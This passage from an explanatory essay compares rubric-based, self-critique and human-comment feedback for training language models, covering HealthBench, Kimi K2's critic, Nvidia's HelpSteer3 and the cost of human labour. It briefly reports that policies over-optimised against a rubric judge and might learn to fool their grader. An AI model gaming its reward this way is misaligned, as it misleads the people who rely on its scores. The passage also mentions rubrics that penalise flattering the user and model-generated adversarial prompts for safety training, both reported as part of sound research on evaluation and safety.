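Model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to draw on. The 1.1-point lead is probably noise, since what appears to be a very similar run scored 37.2%. Reference answers seem to matter more than who writes the criteria, though that is also uncertain. In another test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%.

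Expert answers also seem more useful as a source of grading criteria than as text to imitate, since finetuning on them gave the lowest score in the table. A rubric can reward a good answer that is worded differently from the expert's, and the policy also learns from its bad answers.

One problem with the main results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to fool it would have scored higher. Liu and colleagues found that policies did over-optimise against a judge with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also took policies trained on science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam with an answer key. There, rubrics beat unaided scoring by up to 7% in relative terms, a much smaller gain than the 31% on HealthBench.

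Training uses each rubric to grade 16 answers every time it reaches the rubric's question, whereas Google DeepMind's algorithm reused each comparison about 8 times. But the HealthBench rubrics contain nearly ten criteria per conversation, and writing ten medical criteria surely takes longer than choosing between two answers. A rubric also doesn't depend on what the early policy wrote, so it can keep supplying useful rewards until all the answers to its question meet the same criteria. Those answers then earn equal rewards, and GRPO can't learn from them.

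People would still have to write a rubric for every question, unless models did it for them. Gunjal and colleagues found that question-specific rubrics worked better than one general list used for every question, with items such as "the response is concise" and "the response contains correct information". A general list would save work, but it misses what a particular question requires.

A small model may be able to write specific rubrics. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 19,000 rubrics from a larger model. Three DeepSeek models then used the small model's rubrics to revise their writing. One scored the same as it did with human-curated rubrics, and the other two scored 0.022 and 0.026 higher, with scores of about 0.85. Rubrics can therefore guide revision in addition to scoring, much as comments guide revision in ILF.

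Training with rubrics can also improve a model on tasks the rubrics don't cover. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that one pass of such training raised the completion rate of GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, by 11.4 percentage points on unseen customer-support tasks. The model also gained 6.8 points on a benchmark that includes managing servers and grading coursework. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

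### How Kimi K2 grades itself

Moonshot's self-critique reward uses a few general rubrics for many different requests. The judge is also far stronger than GPT-4o-mini, which may be why general criteria are more useful here. Training has four steps:

1. K2 learns to judge answers by finetuning on a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
2. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a request.
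3. Acting as the critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs under the rubrics and ranks them. The ranking determines the rewards.
4. K2 also answers questions that a program can check, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and staying objective without flattery. Two stricter ones penalise opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh some of the rubrics against its own judgement.

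Suppose K2 writes four answers to someone who wants to ask a flatmate for two months' rent. The best suggests a short, friendly message. The second-best gives similar advice in a long list, the third opens with "Great question!", and the fourth ends with a sentence praising its own tact. Four answers make six pairs to compare. Moonshot doesn't say how it turns the ranking into a number, so this example assumes the reward is the share of comparisons an answer wins. The four rewards are then 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.5.

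K2's training minimises the square of

$$r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\tau$ controls how far training moves from it. For a single answer, the square is smallest when

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)}{\tau}$$

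If $\tau$ is 0.5, the target is for the best answer to become 2.7 times as likely and the worst about a third as likely.

Step 4 is meant to keep the judge from becoming outdated as the policy changes. The critic keeps learning from the current policy's outputs without anyone having to label them. But the labels come from tasks such as maths and programming, so while they might make K2 a more careful judge in general, K2 can't learn from them whether readers would prefer a brisk message or a warm one. Moonshot reports good results for the finished model but doesn't isolate how much this step contributed.

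The K2 team also notes that its rubrics may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because the critic penalises disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and rewards a single clear answer. People write far less under this system, but each sentence matters much more. A mistake in a general rubric affects the reward for every answer that the critic judges, while one mistaken comparison among thousands barely affects a reward model.

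### A critic trained on human comments

Nvidia has had people write feedback on a far larger scale than the studies of 2023. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), it recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five of them each wrote a comment of two to ten sentences on every response, and Nvidia kept the three comments whose overall judgements agreed best. The dataset contains roughly 245,000 comments on 81,642 responses. Other annotators edited 14,461 responses in line with the comments.

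Some of those editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Nvidia had these edits redone and kept the rejected versions as examples of bad editing.

The team finetuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write comments and another to edit responses. The editor returned around 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear flaws. To stop this, the team trained a reward model on comparisons between good edits and bad edits or unchanged responses, then ran reinforcement learning. The editor in this feedback-based system therefore needed a form of RLHF to work properly.

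The responses in the next table came from another Nvidia model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Arena Hard contains difficult requests and AlpacaEval contains easier ones.

| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original response | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Nemotron criticises and edits its own response | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Trained critic, Nemotron edits | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| Trained editor, no comments | 84.5 | 67.4 |
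| Trained critic and editor, no reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained critic and editor, with reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |

The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of the comments, which raised the Arena Hard score by 1.9 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.0. Given the margins of error, either difference could be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible. A model can improve its answer to an easy request without advice, while its answer to a difficult one is more likely to have a flaw that someone needs to point out.

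Comments helped more when Nvidia used more of them. The team generated eight responses to each request, had the critic write 64 comments on each response and kept the 16 that seemed most constructive. The editor revised the responses, and a reward model picked the best revision. This scored 91.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 88.5 when the same reward model picked the best of 16 responses, using about the same amount of generated text. A later version with a different selection model scored 92.7. In a small human evaluation with 44 valid prompts, annotators preferred the full system's response on 16 prompts and the original on 7, and rated the two about the same on the other 21.

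Nvidia then finetuned models on the selected revisions without showing them the comments. For Nemotron, which had written the original responses, this amounted to one round of ILF with a critic trained on human feedback and a reward model to choose the refinements. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the ILF team's 2023 proposal. Nemotron's Arena Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4, with only one attempt per request.

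The critic also let the team reuse human effort on a large scale. They applied the full system to 22,644 prompts, which comes to about 11.6 million model-written comments, or 47 for every human comment in the training data.

But the experiment doesn't show how much the comments contributed to the 3.4-point gain. Picking the best of 16 unedited responses raised Nemotron's score by 3.5 points without any comments. Finetuning on those responses might have worked just as well, but Wang and colleagues don't report that control. Llama 3.3 70B gained far more from the same revisions, rising from 62.4 to 88.8, but Nemotron had started at 85.0, so much of Llama's gain probably came from imitating a stronger model.

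### What people still do

People now do much of their work before the policy writes anything. At Moonshot, they write rubrics and complicated instructions for K2 to follow. They also collect the first prompts for safety training, which a model then develops into more elaborate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Experts supply some of the maths and science questions and answers. People also select high-quality examples that K2 keeps training on during reinforcement learning so that it doesn't forget them.

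People also judge the finished model. Moonshot had people review its safety tests over several rounds, and the same reviewer handled every case in a set to keep the standard consistent. By July 2025, K2 had received more than 3,000 votes on a public site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. These human comparisons are used here to evaluate the model rather than train it.

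Developers can collect human judgements for training more selectively than in 2022 by using methods like Asghari and colleagues' to choose which pairs people label.

### Has the total fallen?

Demand for human training data appears to be growing. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports rising sales at startups that hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports that AI companies pay premium prices for small, custom datasets made by experts. In the same article, investors and insiders put the labs' spending at over $10 billion for one year, apparently 2025, most of it by about five companies. The article cautions that there are no good statistics, so both this estimate and the total for 2026 are uncertain.

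Spending is a poor guide to hours worked, because the work has shifted toward better-paid people. At $15 an hour, $10 billion would buy about 670 million hours. At $125 an hour, the rate *JudgmentBench* used for lawyers recruited through a data company, it would buy 80 million hours, or a year's work for about 40,000 people. The true figures would be lower, since recruiting firms keep a share. Spending could therefore have risen several times over while total hours fell.

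Human effort per output has almost certainly fallen. Gunjal and colleagues use 20,000 medical prompts with 16 answers to each, which makes 320,000 answers in a single pass. If people took 27 minutes to critique each answer, as in the ILF team's code experiment, they would need 144,000 hours. At $23 each, the critiques would cost about $7.4 million, which the largest labs could afford. The delay would be harder to accept, because GRPO can't update the policy and generate the next batch until the current one is scored.

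Total effort is much less likely to have fallen by as much, if it has fallen at all. When each output takes less work to supervise, developers can train on more outputs and in more fields, and each new field needs someone who knows what a good answer looks like. The available evidence fits a shift from many quick comparisons to fewer judgements by more skilled people, with spending still rising.
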